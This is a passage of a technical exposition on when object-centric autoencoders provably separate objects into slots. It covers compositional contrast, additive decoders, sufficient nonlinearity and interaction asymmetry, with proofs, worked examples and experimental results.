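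This extension also relaxes the strict rule about pixels. For example, two balls might share a column, with the red one always two to three units above the blue one. These scenes form a convex set, and if the balls are small enough, they never overlap. A pixel halfway up the column can belong to the red ball in one scene and to the blue ball in another where both balls are higher. The earlier contradiction doesn't arise because it required a scene that combined the two heights, which never occurs here.

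### The compositional contrast and Theorem 2

To use the theorem in training, one needs a number that shows how far a decoder is from being compositional. Brady and colleagues define the compositional contrast as

C(f̂, ẑ) = Σₙ Σ_{k<j} ‖∂f̂ₙ/∂ẑ_k‖ · ‖∂f̂ₙ/∂ẑⱼ‖

For each pixel, the compositional contrast multiplies the strength of the pixel's response to one slot by the strength of its response to another, then adds up these products over all pairs of slots and all pixels. Because no product can be negative, the sum is zero only if every product is zero, which means that every pixel responds to at most one slot.

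In the four-pixel example, consider the mixed code ẑ₁ = z₁ + z₂ and ẑ₂ = z₁ − z₂. Its decoder recovers z₁ as (ẑ₁ + ẑ₂)/2 and z₂ as (ẑ₁ − ẑ₂)/2, and then draws the correct image. The derivatives of each pixel with respect to the two slots are:

| Pixel | True decoder | Mixed decoder | Product for the mixed decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2z₁ | 2, 0 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| z₂ | 0, 1 | 0.5, −0.5 | 0.25 |
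| 3z₂ | 0, 3 | 1.5, −1.5 | 2.25 |

The mixed decoder has a contrast of 0.25 + 1 + 0.25 + 2.25 = 3.75, and the true one has a contrast of 0.

Theorem 2 turns this into a training objective. Let f be a compositional and irreducible diffeomorphism as before, and let the encoder and decoder be differentiable. If, for some λ > 0,

E[‖f̂(ĝ(x)) − x‖² + λ C(f̂, ĝ(x))] = 0

then the encoder slot-identifies the objects. The proof is short, because neither term can be negative and so both must be zero. A reconstruction error of zero makes the encoder and decoder inverses of each other on every possible image, and a contrast of zero makes the decoder compositional. Those are the premises of Theorem 1.

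The theorem only covers a loss of exactly zero, which training never reaches. It gives no bound on how much the slots can mix when the loss is small but positive, and the size of the contrast is a poor guide to how much they do. Like J-ARI, the contrast depends on the scale of the stored numbers. If the stored numbers in the mixed code above were ten times as large, the contrast would fall from 3.75 to 0.0375, with the objects just as mixed. In the example with weak links of 0.001, the wrong model has a contrast of only 0.002. Brady and colleagues note the scale problem and report that it caused no trouble when they trained on the contrast, but they normalised the derivatives when they used the contrast to evaluate image models.

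### A test on synthetic data

Brady and colleagues first tested Theorem 2 on data built to satisfy its assumptions. They drew latent vectors from a Gaussian distribution and divided them into 2, 3 or 5 slots of three numbers each. The numbers were either independent or correlated according to a randomly drawn covariance matrix. They applied the same small random neural network to each slot to produce 20 outputs, then joined the outputs into an observation of 40, 60 or 100 numbers. Each output came from only one slot, so the generator was compositional by construction.

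The paper does not check irreducibility directly. An object with three latent variables and only three outputs would be reducible, because no row could be a weighted sum of the other two. It argues that a reducible object is extremely unlikely with 20 outputs and random weights.

The researchers trained autoencoders on 75,000 samples with the loss from Theorem 2. They used six values of λ, including zero, and ten random seeds for each combination of λ and number of slots, for a total of 180 models. They computed the slot identifiability score every four epochs and compared it with the reconstruction error and the contrast at the same epoch.

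When the latents were independent, every model that made both quantities small scored high, and models that failed to reduce the contrast scored lower. The trend was similar for correlated latents, but their score omits the leakage term, so the evidence that slots exclude information about other objects comes mainly from the independent case.

The experiment shows that ordinary training can find the solution that the theorem guarantees exists, at least for small networks, and that low values of both losses go with approximate recovery. It provides little evidence about images, because each slot's outputs always occupied the same 20 positions, the generator had no occlusion or shared pixels, and the model's slots were the correct size.

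### Why slot models don't train on the contrast

The contrast contains the decoder's derivatives, so reducing it by gradient descent requires differentiating them again, this time with respect to the network weights. The largest decoder in the synthetic test had 15 latent numbers and 100 outputs, so its Jacobian had 1,500 entries. A decoder that turns four slots of 16 numbers into a 64 by 64 colour image has a Jacobian with 12,288 × 64 = 786,432 entries, and every training image has its own Jacobian. Brady and colleagues therefore left direct optimisation on images to future work.

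Existing slot models don't enforce compositionality by design either. In a mixture decoder, the softmax gives every slot a positive share of every pixel, so each slot can influence the whole image, though often only slightly. Trained models may still come close to compositionality, and an experiment with MONet and Slot Attention tested whether they do.

*Interaction Asymmetry* proposes a penalty for Transformer decoders that takes less computation than one based on derivatives. In these decoders, each pixel has an attention weight for each slot, and when that weight is zero, the pixel's derivative with respect to the slot is also zero. Brady and colleagues therefore add up the pairwise products of attention weights instead of derivatives. The network already computes these weights, so the penalty adds almost no computation and needs no second derivatives.

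### Is an irreducible group of pixels an object?

Irreducibility in effect defines what an object is, and one can test this definition on cases where people's intuitions are less clear than they are for a ball.

A car seen from the side might have one latent variable for its position and another for the angle of its spoked wheels. The pixels of the body change only with position and have rank 1. The pixels of the wheels change with both variables and have rank 2. Together they have rank 2, which is less than 1 + 2, so the body and the wheels are dependent. Either part alone would show that the car had moved. The wheels therefore count as part of the car even though they can turn on their own.

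Suppose instead that the car stands on a jack in every image and each wheel turns freely. The body never changes, so its pixels belong to no slot and count as background. The front and rear wheels each have rank 1, and together they have rank 2. A slot that contained both would be reducible, so the wheels count as two objects under the theory.

Two blocks glued together behave like the car. Suppose they share one position but each has its own colour. Each block then has rank 2 and the pair has rank 3. Since 2 + 2 > 3, the pair is one object. If the blocks can also appear apart, each has its own position and they share nothing, so they are two objects in every scene, even when they touch. Whether the blocks count as one object or two depends on which changes are possible across the whole collection of images, so it can't be determined from a single photograph.

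Suppose a person's latent variables are the position of the torso and the angles of the two arms. The left arm has rank 2, because its pixels depend on both its angle and the torso's position. The rest of the body also has rank 2. The whole person has rank 3, which is less than the sum of the two parts' ranks, so the person is one object. Other ways of dividing the pixels give the same result as long as the pixels within each arm respond to the two movements in varying proportions. But if the torso never moves, as in images of someone sitting at a desk, the two arms share no latent variable and count as separate objects. They become one object again if both sleeves have the same colour and that colour varies between images.

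Brady and colleagues relate their definition to two ideas from psychology. The Gestalt law of common fate says that people group together things that move together. A Spelke object, named after the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, is something whose parts move together. If position is the shared information, irreducibility agrees with both ideas. But it doesn't require observed motion, since it concerns how the pixels of a single image would respond to a small change. The shared information can also be another property, such as colour or texture, which relates irreducibility to the Gestalt law that people group similar things together.

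If any shared property can join parts into one object, the resulting objects can be odd. For example, a collection might contain pictures of two chairs that stand in unrelated places but always have exactly the same colour, which varies from picture to picture. The colour is then a single latent variable that affects both chairs. Keeping the chairs in separate slots would violate compositionality, while a slot that contains both is irreducible. The pair therefore counts as one object under the theory, although most people would see two chairs. If the colours can differ even slightly, each chair has its own colour variable and the pair counts as two objects.

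The definition also allows only one level of description. If a person is an object, their arm can't be another, because the arm's pixels depend on the position of the whole body. Brady and colleagues mention part-whole hierarchies as a possible extension, and say the definition of compositionality would have to change to allow for interacting parts.

### Whether the conditions are necessary

The theorem gives sufficient conditions for recovery. Brady and colleagues conjectured the converse, that if the generator satisfies their assumptions, any encoder that slot-identifies the objects must be invertible and have a compositional inverse.

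This follows from the definition. Slot identifiability means that ĝ(f(z)) = h(z), where h recodes each slot separately and may change their order. Then ĝ = h∘f⁻¹, whose inverse is f∘h⁻¹. By the chain rule, a pixel's derivative with respect to a learned slot equals its derivative with respect to the matching true slot, multiplied by the Jacobian of the inverse recoding. A pixel that depends on at most one true slot therefore depends on at most one learned slot. For these generators, if a decoder inverts its encoder but lets two slots influence the same pixel, the model hasn't separated the objects.

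The assumptions about the generator itself are sufficient but not necessary. For instance, one of the K objects may be reducible. The proof still shows that each of the other K − 1 objects gets its own slot and that these slots are completely filled, so the last object must go into the last slot. Lachapelle and colleagues also proved that recovery is possible without compositionality, for generators in which several objects contribute to the same pixel.

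## Additive decoders: images as sums of single-object images

Compositionality allows only one object to influence each pixel in a given scene. Lachapelle and colleagues relax this rule by letting several objects influence the same pixel, as long as the pixel's value is the sum of their contributions. This is easy to build into a model, by giving each slot its own network that outputs a full-size image and having the decoder add the images. Training then needs only the reconstruction error, with no penalty on derivatives.

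### The additive form

A generator or decoder is additive if

f(z) = f₁(z₁) + … + f_K(z_K)

where f_k(z_k) is an image that depends only on slot k. For two balls on a black background, f₁ draws the red ball on black and f₂ draws the blue one. A fixed background can go into either image or be split between them.

In an additive image, moving one object changes the pixels by the same amounts wherever the other objects are. Write f(high, low) for the image with the red ball high and the blue ball low. Then

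f(high, high) = f(high, low) + f(low, high) − f(low, low)

This identity fails when one ball hides part of the other, a limitation discussed in a later section. But *Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2025) points out that additivity does permit semi-transparent objects if their colours add exactly and they don't bend light. Lachapelle and colleagues also allow a known invertible function to be applied to the sum. Coloured filters, for example, multiply the light passing through them by some factor, so taking the logarithm of each pixel gives an additive image.

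A twice-differentiable generator is additive exactly when, for every pixel i, the second derivative ∂²fᵢ/∂z_a∂z_b is zero whenever a and b belong to different slots. Each pixel's Hessian, the matrix of these second derivatives, is then block-diagonal when sorted by slot.

One direction is immediate. Differentiating the sum with respect to a variable in slot 1 leaves only f₁, which doesn't depend on slot 2, so the next derivative is zero. For the other direction, suppose the cross derivatives are zero. The image's response to slot 1 is then the same for every value of slot 2, so we can compute it with slot 2 set to zero. Adding up the responses along a path from the origin gives

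f(z₁, z₂) = f(z₁, 0) + f(0, z₂) − f(0, 0)

which is a sum of one image per slot. This argument assumes that every combination of latent values is possible.

The Hessian also shows why every twice-differentiable compositional generator is additive. Suppose a pixel responds to the red ball in some scene. By continuity it also responds to the red ball in all nearby scenes, so it can't respond to the blue one there. Its derivative with respect to the blue ball is zero in all those scenes, and so are the cross derivatives. If the pixel responds to neither ball, either the same is true in all nearby scenes, and every second derivative is zero, or the scene is a limit of scenes in which the pixel does respond to a ball, and the cross derivatives are zero by continuity.

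The converse is false. A pixel with the value z₁ + z₂ is additive, but it responds to both slots. Additive generators are therefore a strictly larger class, although the 2023 theorem of Brady and colleagues has a weaker smoothness assumption, requiring only one derivative.

### Why the images must be nonlinear

Additivity is a looser constraint than compositionality, so it also allows more incorrect decoders. The four-pixel generator of the previous section, (z₁, 2z₁, z₂, 3z₂), has a mixed decoder that reconstructs every image and whose first pixel is (ẑ₁ + ẑ₂)/2. Compositionality excludes this decoder, but additivity allows it because each pixel is a sum of one term per slot (ẑ₁/2 + ẑ₂/2 for the first pixel).

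If the generator is linear, an additive decoder can reconstruct every image perfectly while its slots mix the true ones. Suppose f(z) = Az, and let V be any invertible matrix. The decoder AVz is additive, and it reconstructs perfectly if the encoder applies V⁻¹ to the true latents, however V mixes the slots. Two fixed lamps that vary only in brightness are an example, because the image is the dark room plus a multiple of each lamp's light. If the lamps light different pixels, a compositional decoder would separate them, but an additive decoder might not.

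Lachapelle and colleagues therefore assume that the generator is sufficiently nonlinear. This condition uses the first derivatives of each slot's image with respect to the slot's variables, and the second derivatives with respect to every pair of those variables, including a variable paired with itself. Each derivative is a list with one number per pixel value. The generator is sufficiently nonlinear if, in every training scene, the lists from all slots together are linearly independent, meaning that no list is a weighted sum of the others.

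A slot with M variables contributes M + M(M + 1)/2 lists. Two balls that move only up and down give four lists in total, and two balls that move in a plane give ten. The image must have at least as many pixel values as there are lists, and 12,288 pixel values are more than enough for these examples. A linear generator fails the test because all its second derivatives are zero.

### The proof of local recovery

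Lachapelle and colleagues' first theorem assumes that the generator f and the learned decoder f̂ are both additive, with slots of the same sizes, and that both are invertible and twice differentiable, as are their inverses. It also assumes a continuous encoder, a sufficiently nonlinear generator and perfect reconstruction of the training images. Under these conditions, each true slot depends on exactly one learned slot in the neighbourhood of every training scene.

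Let v be the map from the learned code to the true latents. Perfect reconstruction means that f(v(ẑ)) = f̂(ẑ). With two slots of one number each, this becomes

f₁(v₁(ẑ)) + f₂(v₂(ẑ)) = f̂₁(ẑ₁) + f̂₂(ẑ₂)

The proof differentiates both sides with respect to ẑ₁:

f₁′ ∂₁v₁ + f₂′ ∂₁v₂ = f̂₁′(ẑ₁)

The right side no longer contains ẑ₂, so differentiating with respect to ẑ₂ makes it zero:

f₁′ ∂₁∂₂v₁ + f₁″ ∂₁v₁ ∂₂v₁ + f₂′ ∂₁∂₂v₂ + f₂″ ∂₁v₂ ∂₂v₂ = 0

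Here f₁′, f₁″, f₂′ and f₂″ are the four lists from the definition, with one entry per pixel value. The factors that multiply them are single numbers, the same for every pixel. Because the lists are linearly independent, a weighted sum of them can be zero only if every weight is zero. In particular,

∂₁v₁ ∂₂v₁ = 0 and ∂₁v₂ ∂₂v₂ = 0

Near each scene, the first and second true latents therefore each depend on at most one learned number. They can't both depend on the same one, because v is invertible.

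Slots with several variables need one more step. Suppose the red ball's x came from learned slot 1 and its y from learned slot 2. Each coordinate would depend on only one learned slot, so the equations above would hold. But the second derivative with respect to x and y is also on the list, and its weight must be zero too:

∂ⱼx ∂ⱼ′y + ∂ⱼ′x ∂ⱼy = 0

for every variable j in slot 1 and j′ in slot 2. In this case the second product is zero, while the first is nonzero for some choice of j and j′. This is a contradiction, so both coordinates come from the same slot.

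The proof adapts a nonlinear ICA proof that relies on an extra observed variable. In that proof, the logarithm of the latents' density is a sum with one term per latent, and each value of the extra variable gives another equation. With an additive decoder, the image itself is the sum and each pixel gives an equation, so the proof needs no extra variable and the latents can depend on one another in any way.

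### A worked example

Lachapelle and colleagues give a small generator that satisfies the condition. It has two latents and four outputs:

f(z) = [z₁, z₁², z₁³, z₁⁴] + [(z₂ + 1), (z₂ + 1)², (z₂ + 1)³, (z₂ + 1)⁴]

where z₁ lies between −1 and 0, and z₂ between 0 and 1. With u = z₁ and w = z₂ + 1, the four lists are the columns of this matrix:

| Output | ∂/∂z₁ | ∂²/∂z₁² | ∂/∂z₂ | ∂²/∂z₂² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
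| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2u | 2 | 2w | 2 |
| 3 | 3u² | 6u | 3w² | 6w |
| 4 | 4u³ | 12u² | 4w³ | 12w² |

The columns are linearly independent if the determinant isn't zero. Lachapelle and colleagues checked this numerically over the square, but there is also an exact formula. Dividing the rows by 1, 2, 3 and 4 leaves a standard matrix (a confluent Vandermonde matrix) whose determinant is (w − u)⁴. The full determinant is therefore

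24(w − u)⁴ = 24(z₂ + 1 − z₁)⁴

At z = (−0.5, 0.5), u is −0.5 and w is 1.5, so the formula gives 24 × 2⁴ = 384. Expanding the determinant directly also gives 72 + 432 − 120 = 384. Since w is at least 1 and u is at most 0, the determinant is at least 24, so the condition holds everywhere on the square.

If u and w could be equal, the determinant would be zero at those points. Swapping the values of u and w also leaves the outputs unchanged, so the generator would not be invertible if both had the same range. Two identical balls cause the same problem.

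Shortening the example shows why some nonlinearity may not be enough. Suppose the generator had only its first two outputs, u + w and u² + w². On this square it would still be invertible. Now rotate the code by 45 degrees:

a = (u + w)/√2 and b = (w − u)/√2

The outputs become √2·a and a² + b², both additive in a and b. An additive decoder could therefore reconstruct them exactly from the rotated code, even though the generator is nonlinear. The third output rules out the rotation, because u³ + w³ becomes (a³ + 3ab²)/√2, and the term ab² is not a sum of a function of a and a function of b. The theorem needs a fourth output because its proof has to exclude every smooth recoding that mixes the slots, which takes four independent equations.

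### Whether real objects meet the condition

Lachapelle and colleagues tested sufficient nonlinearity on a program that draws two smooth coloured balls, each with a variable height. They scaled the four lists of derivatives to length one and computed the volume of the four-dimensional box they span, which is 0 if the lists are dependent and 1 if they are all at right angles. The lowest volume over a grid of scenes was about 0.97. A high value is expected because lists for different balls barely overlap, and for a symmetric ball, the first derivative has opposite signs above and below the centre while the second derivative has the same sign.

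The condition is easy to violate, however. Suppose each ball has a variable brightness b as well as a height p, so that its image is b·s(p), where s(p) is a ball of standard brightness. The second derivative with respect to b is zero, so the lists are dependent. Measuring brightness on another scale doesn't help, because the first and second derivatives with respect to brightness are then both multiples of s(p). Matthes and colleagues use a weaker condition that allows some dependence among the derivatives within a slot. This example violates that condition too, because the mixed derivative with respect to b and p is a multiple of the first derivative with respect to p.

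Yet an additive decoder does separate these balls if s, s′ and s″ for both balls are linearly independent and neither brightness is zero. In the proof, the weight of s″ then shows that each height depends on one learned slot, and the weight of s′ shows that the ball's brightness depends on the same slot. So recovery can succeed without sufficient nonlinearity, though it fails for the two lamps, whose only variable is brightness.

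### From local to global recovery

The first theorem guarantees only local recovery, meaning that near each scene, each true slot depends on one learned slot. Global recovery, which corresponds to slot identifiability, requires the same pairing and recoding in all scenes.

Suppose the training images show both balls in the bottom quarter of the picture or both in the top quarter. An additive decoder could then work as follows:

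| Network | Number up to 0.25 | Number from 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Slot 1 | red ball at that height | blue ball at that height |
| Slot 2 | blue ball at that height | red ball at that height |

A scene with red at 0.1 and blue at 0.2 gets the code (0.1, 0.2), and one with red at 0.8 and blue at 0.9 gets the code (0.9, 0.8). Reconstruction is perfect, and for small changes around any training scene, each slot follows one ball. But slot 1 holds the red ball in some images and the blue ball in others, so decoding (0.1, 0.8) produces an image with two red balls.

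The swap is possible because no training image lies between the two groups. Lachapelle and colleagues' second theorem therefore requires the support to be path-connected, meaning that a continuous path of possible scenes joins any two scenes. The pairing can't change along such a path. Path-connectedness is much weaker than the convexity Wiedemer and colleagues assumed. For example, an L-shaped support is path-connected but not convex.

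Both theorems also require the support to be regularly closed, meaning that every scene in it either can vary slightly in all directions or is arbitrarily close to scenes that can. Any distribution with a density satisfies this condition. The condition fails if each ball has one of a few fixed colours, or if the two balls are always at exactly the same height.

Even on a connected support, the recoding of a slot can depend on another slot. Lachapelle and colleagues give an example with a U-shaped support. Scenes with the same value in slot 2 can lie in either arm, and any path between the arms must change that value. The recoding of slot 2 differs slightly between the arms, so a learned value of −0.5 stands for a true value of 0.625 in one arm and 0.607 in the other.

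To exclude such cases, the second theorem adds the premise that each single-object image is injective, so that different properties of an object always give different images of it. This applies to the true generator and to the learned decoder. The proof compares first derivatives and adds them up along a path, which gives

f̂_k(ẑ_k) = f_j(v_j(ẑ)) + c_k

where j is the object paired with slot k and c_k is a constant image. The left side depends only on ẑ_k. If slot k has the same value in two scenes, its network draws the same picture in both, so the object must have the same image in both. By injectivity, the object then has the same properties, and v_j depends on slot k alone.

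The constants c_k sum to zero across slots, which leaves an ambiguity in the single-slot images but doesn't affect the slots. For example, one network can add a grey patch to every image if another always subtracts it. The patch appears in the single-slot images but not in the reconstruction, so someone inspecting the slot images could mistake it for part of an object.

In *Interaction Asymmetry*, Brady and colleagues replace injectivity with a condition on the support. If we fix the value of any one slot, the scenes that remain must form a path-connected set. The U-shaped support violates this condition, because fixing slot 2 can leave two separate pieces.

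Lachapelle and colleagues also trained an additive decoder on a disconnected support, where one ball could be at any height and the other was always in the lowest or highest quarter. Over ten random seeds, the mean Latent Matching Score was 69.5 per cent, compared with 91.5 per cent on a connected L-shaped support. But in the median run the slots had not swapped, and each learned number followed one ball. The score was low because the number for one ball did not rise or fall steadily with its height, which lowers the Spearman correlation used in the score. When a ball's possible heights form two separate ranges, an invertible recoding can flip one range and leave the other unchanged. This still counts as recovery under the definition, so the drop in the score probably overstates how much recovery worsened.

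### How finely to divide the code

The theorems assume that the division of the code into slots is fixed in advance. Smaller slots give a stronger guarantee, and if every slot holds a single number, the model recovers each latent separately. But the image must then be a sum with one term per latent, and few images have that form.

A ball that moves in a plane shows the problem. If its x and y were in separate slots, additivity would require

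f(right, top) = f(right, bottom) + f(left, top) − f(left, bottom)

The right side shows two balls and a dark hole instead of one ball in the top-right corner, so x and y must share a slot. But if all the latents of a scene share one slot, every generator is additive and the theorem gives no separation. Lachapelle and colleagues call this a trade-off between identifiability and expressivity, and leave open whether a model could learn the right division from data.

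The finest division corresponds to a method that predates the theory. In *The Hessian Penalty*, Peebles, Peebles and colleagues (2020) trained image generators with a penalty on the squares of all off-diagonal entries of the Hessian H. Instead of computing H, they estimated the variance of vᵀHv, where v is a vector whose entries are randomly 1 or −1. This variance is twice the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries. With two latents, for instance, v = (1, 1) gives H₁₁ + H₂₂ + 2H₁₂, and v = (1, −1) gives H₁₁ + H₂₂ − 2H₁₂, so the two values differ only if H₁₂ isn't zero. They estimated vᵀHv from the generator's outputs at z, z + εv and z − εv, and two random vectors were usually enough.

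Lachapelle and colleagues proved that a zero penalty is equivalent to additivity with one latent per slot, and they offer their theory as an explanation for the method's success. *Diverse Influence Component Analysis* (2025) notes that the additive decoder's architecture enforces the structure that the penalty encourages during training.

The explanation fits only part of what Peebles and colleagues found. They used generative adversarial networks, which have no encoder and learn to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. On CLEVR scenes with two objects, one latent of the penalised model mostly moved the left object up and down. Before the penalty, it had also changed the other object a great deal. But another latent of the penalised model changed the colours of both objects together.

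The brightness example suggests a reason for this failure. The second derivative of b·s(p) with respect to b and p isn't zero, so even the correct code, with a brightness and a height for each ball, incurs a penalty. Replacing the two brightnesses with their sum and difference, each divided by √2, leaves every pixel's total penalty unchanged, so the penalty doesn't favor keeping the brightnesses separate. A penalty only on entries between slots would avoid this, because it would be zero when each ball's height and brightness shared a slot and positive for the mixed code.

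Attributes of a single object, such as its colour and shape, also don't usually add up to an image. This is consistent with *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias*, which found that an additive decoder alone did not separate attributes. The decoder also failed to separate objects in the same tests, which the trade-off doesn't explain. The theorem guarantees that objects will be separated only if the images are sums of single-object images and the slots have the right sizes.

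### The experiment with two balls

Lachapelle and colleagues tested the theory on BlockLatents, a dataset of 64 by 64 colour images of two balls that move in a plane. They removed all images in which one ball hid part of the other, because an additive decoder can't produce them. In one version of the data, the balls' positions were independent except for the dependence this removal introduced. In the other, the first ball's position determined which of two quadrants the second ball was in.

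Both models used the same encoder, a code of four numbers and 50,000 training images, and were trained only to reconstruct the images. The ordinary decoder was a single network, while the additive decoder summed the images from two networks of nearly the same design, each of which received two of the four numbers. The table gives the mean Latent Matching Score in per cent over ten random seeds, with its standard error.

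| Positions | Ordinary decoder | Additive decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 53.9 ± 7.6 | 92.2 ± 4.9 |
| Dependent | 78.1 ± 2.9 | 99.9 ± 0.02 |

Both decoders learned to produce similar images with small errors, but from differently organised codes, so better reconstruction doesn't explain the difference. With independent positions, the mean reconstruction error was 0.02 for the ordinary decoder and 0.03 for the additive one. With dependent positions, it was 0.02 for the ordinary decoder and 0.01 for the additive one.

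Lachapelle and colleagues also moved one ball at a time along one axis and recorded which numbers in the code changed. In the median run with an additive decoder, at most two numbers changed, which is the correct result. With the ordinary decoder, more than two changed even in the best run.

When the balls' positions were independent, a couple of the ten additive runs failed and the others recovered the balls almost perfectly, which explains the large standard error. In the worst run, the decoder drew only one of the two balls. The theorem assumes perfect reconstruction, so this failure doesn't contradict it, but it shows that training doesn't always reach the solution the theorem describes.

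The result for dependent positions is stronger than it looks. Under the sampling rule, the support has two parts, one for each quadrant where the second ball can lie, and they touch only where the first ball is exactly on a certain arc and the second is exactly at the centre of the image. The support is therefore connected in theory, but a finite training set will contain practically no images near the connection. The slots could have swapped between the two parts with little increase in reconstruction error, but the score of 99.9 per cent means that they did not. Something besides the theorem's premises, perhaps the smoothness of the encoder, must have favoured pairing each slot with the same ball in both parts.

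The balls never overlap, so each pixel in these images depends on at most one ball at a time. This makes the images compositional as well as additive, and the experiment shows that an additive decoder can separate objects in such images. It does not test images in which several objects contribute to the same pixel, which only the additive theorem covers.

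## Objects that interact: the interaction asymmetry condition

An additive decoder can sum the contributions of several objects to an image, but it can't let one object change how another contributes. In *Interaction Asymmetry* (ICLR 2025), Brady and colleagues give the example of a purple cylinder reflected in the side of a gold cube. The cylinder changes some of the cube's pixels but not its structure. The parts of a single object depend on one another more tightly. For example, the front and back halves of a car have to move together for it to remain a car.

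Brady and colleagues turn this contrast into an assumption called interaction asymmetry, under which parts of the same object interact in more complex ways than parts of different objects. A "part" is a group of latent variables. A decoder that can render only the simpler interactions between slots can't split one object across several slots, because it would then have to render the more complex interactions between them.

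### Interaction order

Let x be a pixel, and let zᵢ and zⱼ be variables from two different slots. The slots have no interaction, or order 0, if

(∂x/∂zᵢ)(∂x/∂zⱼ) = 0

for every pixel, every scene and every such pair of variables. They interact at most at order 1 if

∂²x/∂zᵢ∂zⱼ = 0

For n of at least 1, two slots interact at most at order n if every derivative of the pixel's value of order n + 1 that includes a variable from each slot is zero. At order 1, a variable zᵢ from one slot and a variable zⱼ from the other may both affect the pixel, but neither changes how strongly the pixel responds to the other. At order 2, zⱼ may change the response to zᵢ, but only at a constant rate, because every third derivative that includes both variables is zero.

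| Pixel | Effect of z₂ | Order |
|---|---|---|
| z₁³ | none | 0 |
| z₁³ + z₂³ | adds an amount that doesn't depend on z₁ | 1 |
| z₁z₂ | changes the response to z₁ at a constant rate | 2 |
| z₁ⁿ⁻¹z₂ | the nth mixed derivative is (n − 1)!, and the next ones are zero | n |
| exp(z₁z₂) | mixed derivatives of every order remain | no finite order |

Suppose the cube reflects the cylinder, and a pixel on the cube has the value u + rc, where u is the cube's own colour, r is its shininess and c is the cylinder's brightness. If all cubes are equally shiny, r is a constant and the pixel is additive. If shininess varies between images, r belongs to the cube's slot, and the product rc is an interaction of order 2.

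### The assumption

Interaction asymmetry holds if there is a number n such that

- any two different slots interact at most at order n, and
- in every scene, however one divides the variables of a slot into two groups, the groups interact at order n + 1.

Not every pair of variables in a slot has to interact, as long as the variables cannot be divided into groups that don't interact with each other. If a slot holds a single number, the second condition means that the (n + 1)th derivative of the image with respect to that number is never zero.

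Raising n allows more complex interactions between objects but also requires more complex interactions within them. The four-pixel generator (z₁, 2z₁, z₂, 3z₂) satisfies the assumption for n = 0 but not for n = 1, because all its second derivatives are zero.

Brady and colleagues list as a limitation that a single n must apply to all pairs of slots in all scenes, although only a few objects in an image usually interact. One complicated interaction anywhere in the collection of images therefore raises the complexity that every object must have in every scene. Objects that don't interact cause no problem themselves, since the bound is "at most n".

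They also doubt that the assumption suits every kind of concept. If an object's x and y positions were separate slots, each would hold one number with a fairly simple effect, and that effect might be no more complex than the interaction between the two slots.

### Why the choice of variables matters

Suppose one slot holds a and b and draws a pixel with the value ab. The second derivative with respect to a and b is 1, so the two variables seem to belong together. But the same slot could store u = a + b and v = a − b, which carry the same information. The pixel is then

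ab = (u² − v²)/4

and u and v have no second-order interaction. A decoder with at most order 1 could put u in one slot and v in another.

Brady and colleagues therefore require the assumption to hold for all equivalent generators, meaning every version of f obtained by an invertible linear change of variables within each slot. For n = 1, adding a second pixel, a², satisfies this requirement. The pixel a² has no mixed derivative in the new variables only if one of them changes b but not a. The other must then change a, so the pixel ab has a nonzero mixed derivative.

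Matthes and colleagues achieve the same goal without using equivalent generators. They call a slot irreducible if every way of splitting its possible directions of change into two sets leaves such an interaction between the sets. This definition doesn't depend on which variables describe the directions.

### Sufficient independence

Even with this requirement, interaction asymmetry doesn't guarantee recovery. The shortened example from the additive theory, with outputs u + w and u² + w², is a counterexample. Its slots interact at order 1, and each has a nonzero second derivative, so it satisfies the assumption for n = 1. Yet an additive decoder can reconstruct both outputs from the code rotated by 45 degrees. The second derivatives with respect to u and w are both (0, 2), so one slot's complexity can cancel the other's.

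Brady and colleagues exclude such cancellations with a condition called sufficient independence. For order 1, let Jₖ be the matrix of first derivatives for slot k and Hₖ the matrix of second derivatives within that slot, each with one row per pixel value. The condition is

rank [J₁, H₁, …, J_K, H_K] = Σₖ (rank Jₖ + rank Hₖ)

This means that no nonzero list can be built both from the columns of one of these matrices and from the columns of the others. In the shortened example, the left side is at most 2, because there are only two outputs, while the right side is 4.

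For order 2, Brady and colleagues define Lₖ as slot k's first derivatives together with all second derivatives that involve at least one of its variables, and Tₖ as the third derivatives within the slot. They then require

rank [L₁, T₁, …, L_K, T_K] = Σₖ (rank Lₖ + rank Tₖ)

As printed, this condition can't hold for objects that interact at order 2. If ∂²f/∂z₁∂z₂ is nonzero, it is a column of both L₁ and L₂, so the right side counts it twice and the left side only once. The condition therefore allows only additive generators, which the order 1 theorem already covers.

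This looks like a mistake in the statement rather than a flaw in the method. The proof requires the columns of each Tₖ to be independent of the other slots' third derivatives and of all lower derivatives, but the lower derivatives may depend on one another. Matthes and colleagues use a condition of this weaker form, separability.

The number of pixel values needed grows with the order. Brady and colleagues' count, which includes each second derivative only once, is

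Σₖ Mₖ(Mₖ + 1)(Mₖ + 2)/6 + D(D + 1)/2 + D

for order 2, where Mₖ is the number of variables in slot k and D is the total. Two balls that move in a plane need 22 pixel values instead of the 10 needed at order 1. Six objects with five variables each need 705, which is still far below the 12,288 in a small colour image.

### Theorem 4.3 and the argument behind it

The main theorem of Brady and colleagues covers n = 0, 1 and 2. It assumes that f is a diffeomorphism with n + 1 continuous derivatives, and that f satisfies sufficient independence as well as interaction asymmetry for all equivalent generators. The support must be regularly closed and path-connected, and it must stay path-connected when one fixes any one slot. The learned slots must have the same sizes as the true ones. Under these conditions, a decoder recovers the slots if it is a diffeomorphism from the learned codes to the training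 images and its slots interact at most at order n.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the model spreads one object over two learned slots. Since it loses no information, it must store different parts of the object in different slots. These parts interact at order n + 1, but the decoder can't produce interactions of that order between slots. This is a contradiction unless the model's recoding of the latents removes the interaction, which the remaining assumptions rule out.

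For order 2, let v be the map from the learned code to the true latents, so that f(v(ẑ)) = f̂(ẑ). Differentiate both sides three times, with respect to entries a and b from different learned slots and any entry c. The left side then contains

- third derivatives of f, multiplied by three first derivatives of v,
- second derivatives of f, multiplied by a first and a second derivative of v, and
- first derivatives of f, multiplied by a third derivative of v.

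The right side is zero because f̂ has at most order 2. Third derivatives of f that involve several true slots are zero for the same reason. Sufficient independence, in its corrected form, then implies that the remaining third-derivative terms vanish separately for each true slot. If slot k holds one number, this gives

(∂³f/∂zₖ³) ∂ₐvₖ ∂_b vₖ ∂_c vₖ = 0

Interaction asymmetry requires the third derivative of f to be nonzero. Setting c = b leaves ∂ₐvₖ(∂_b vₖ)² = 0, so zₖ can't depend on both a and b.

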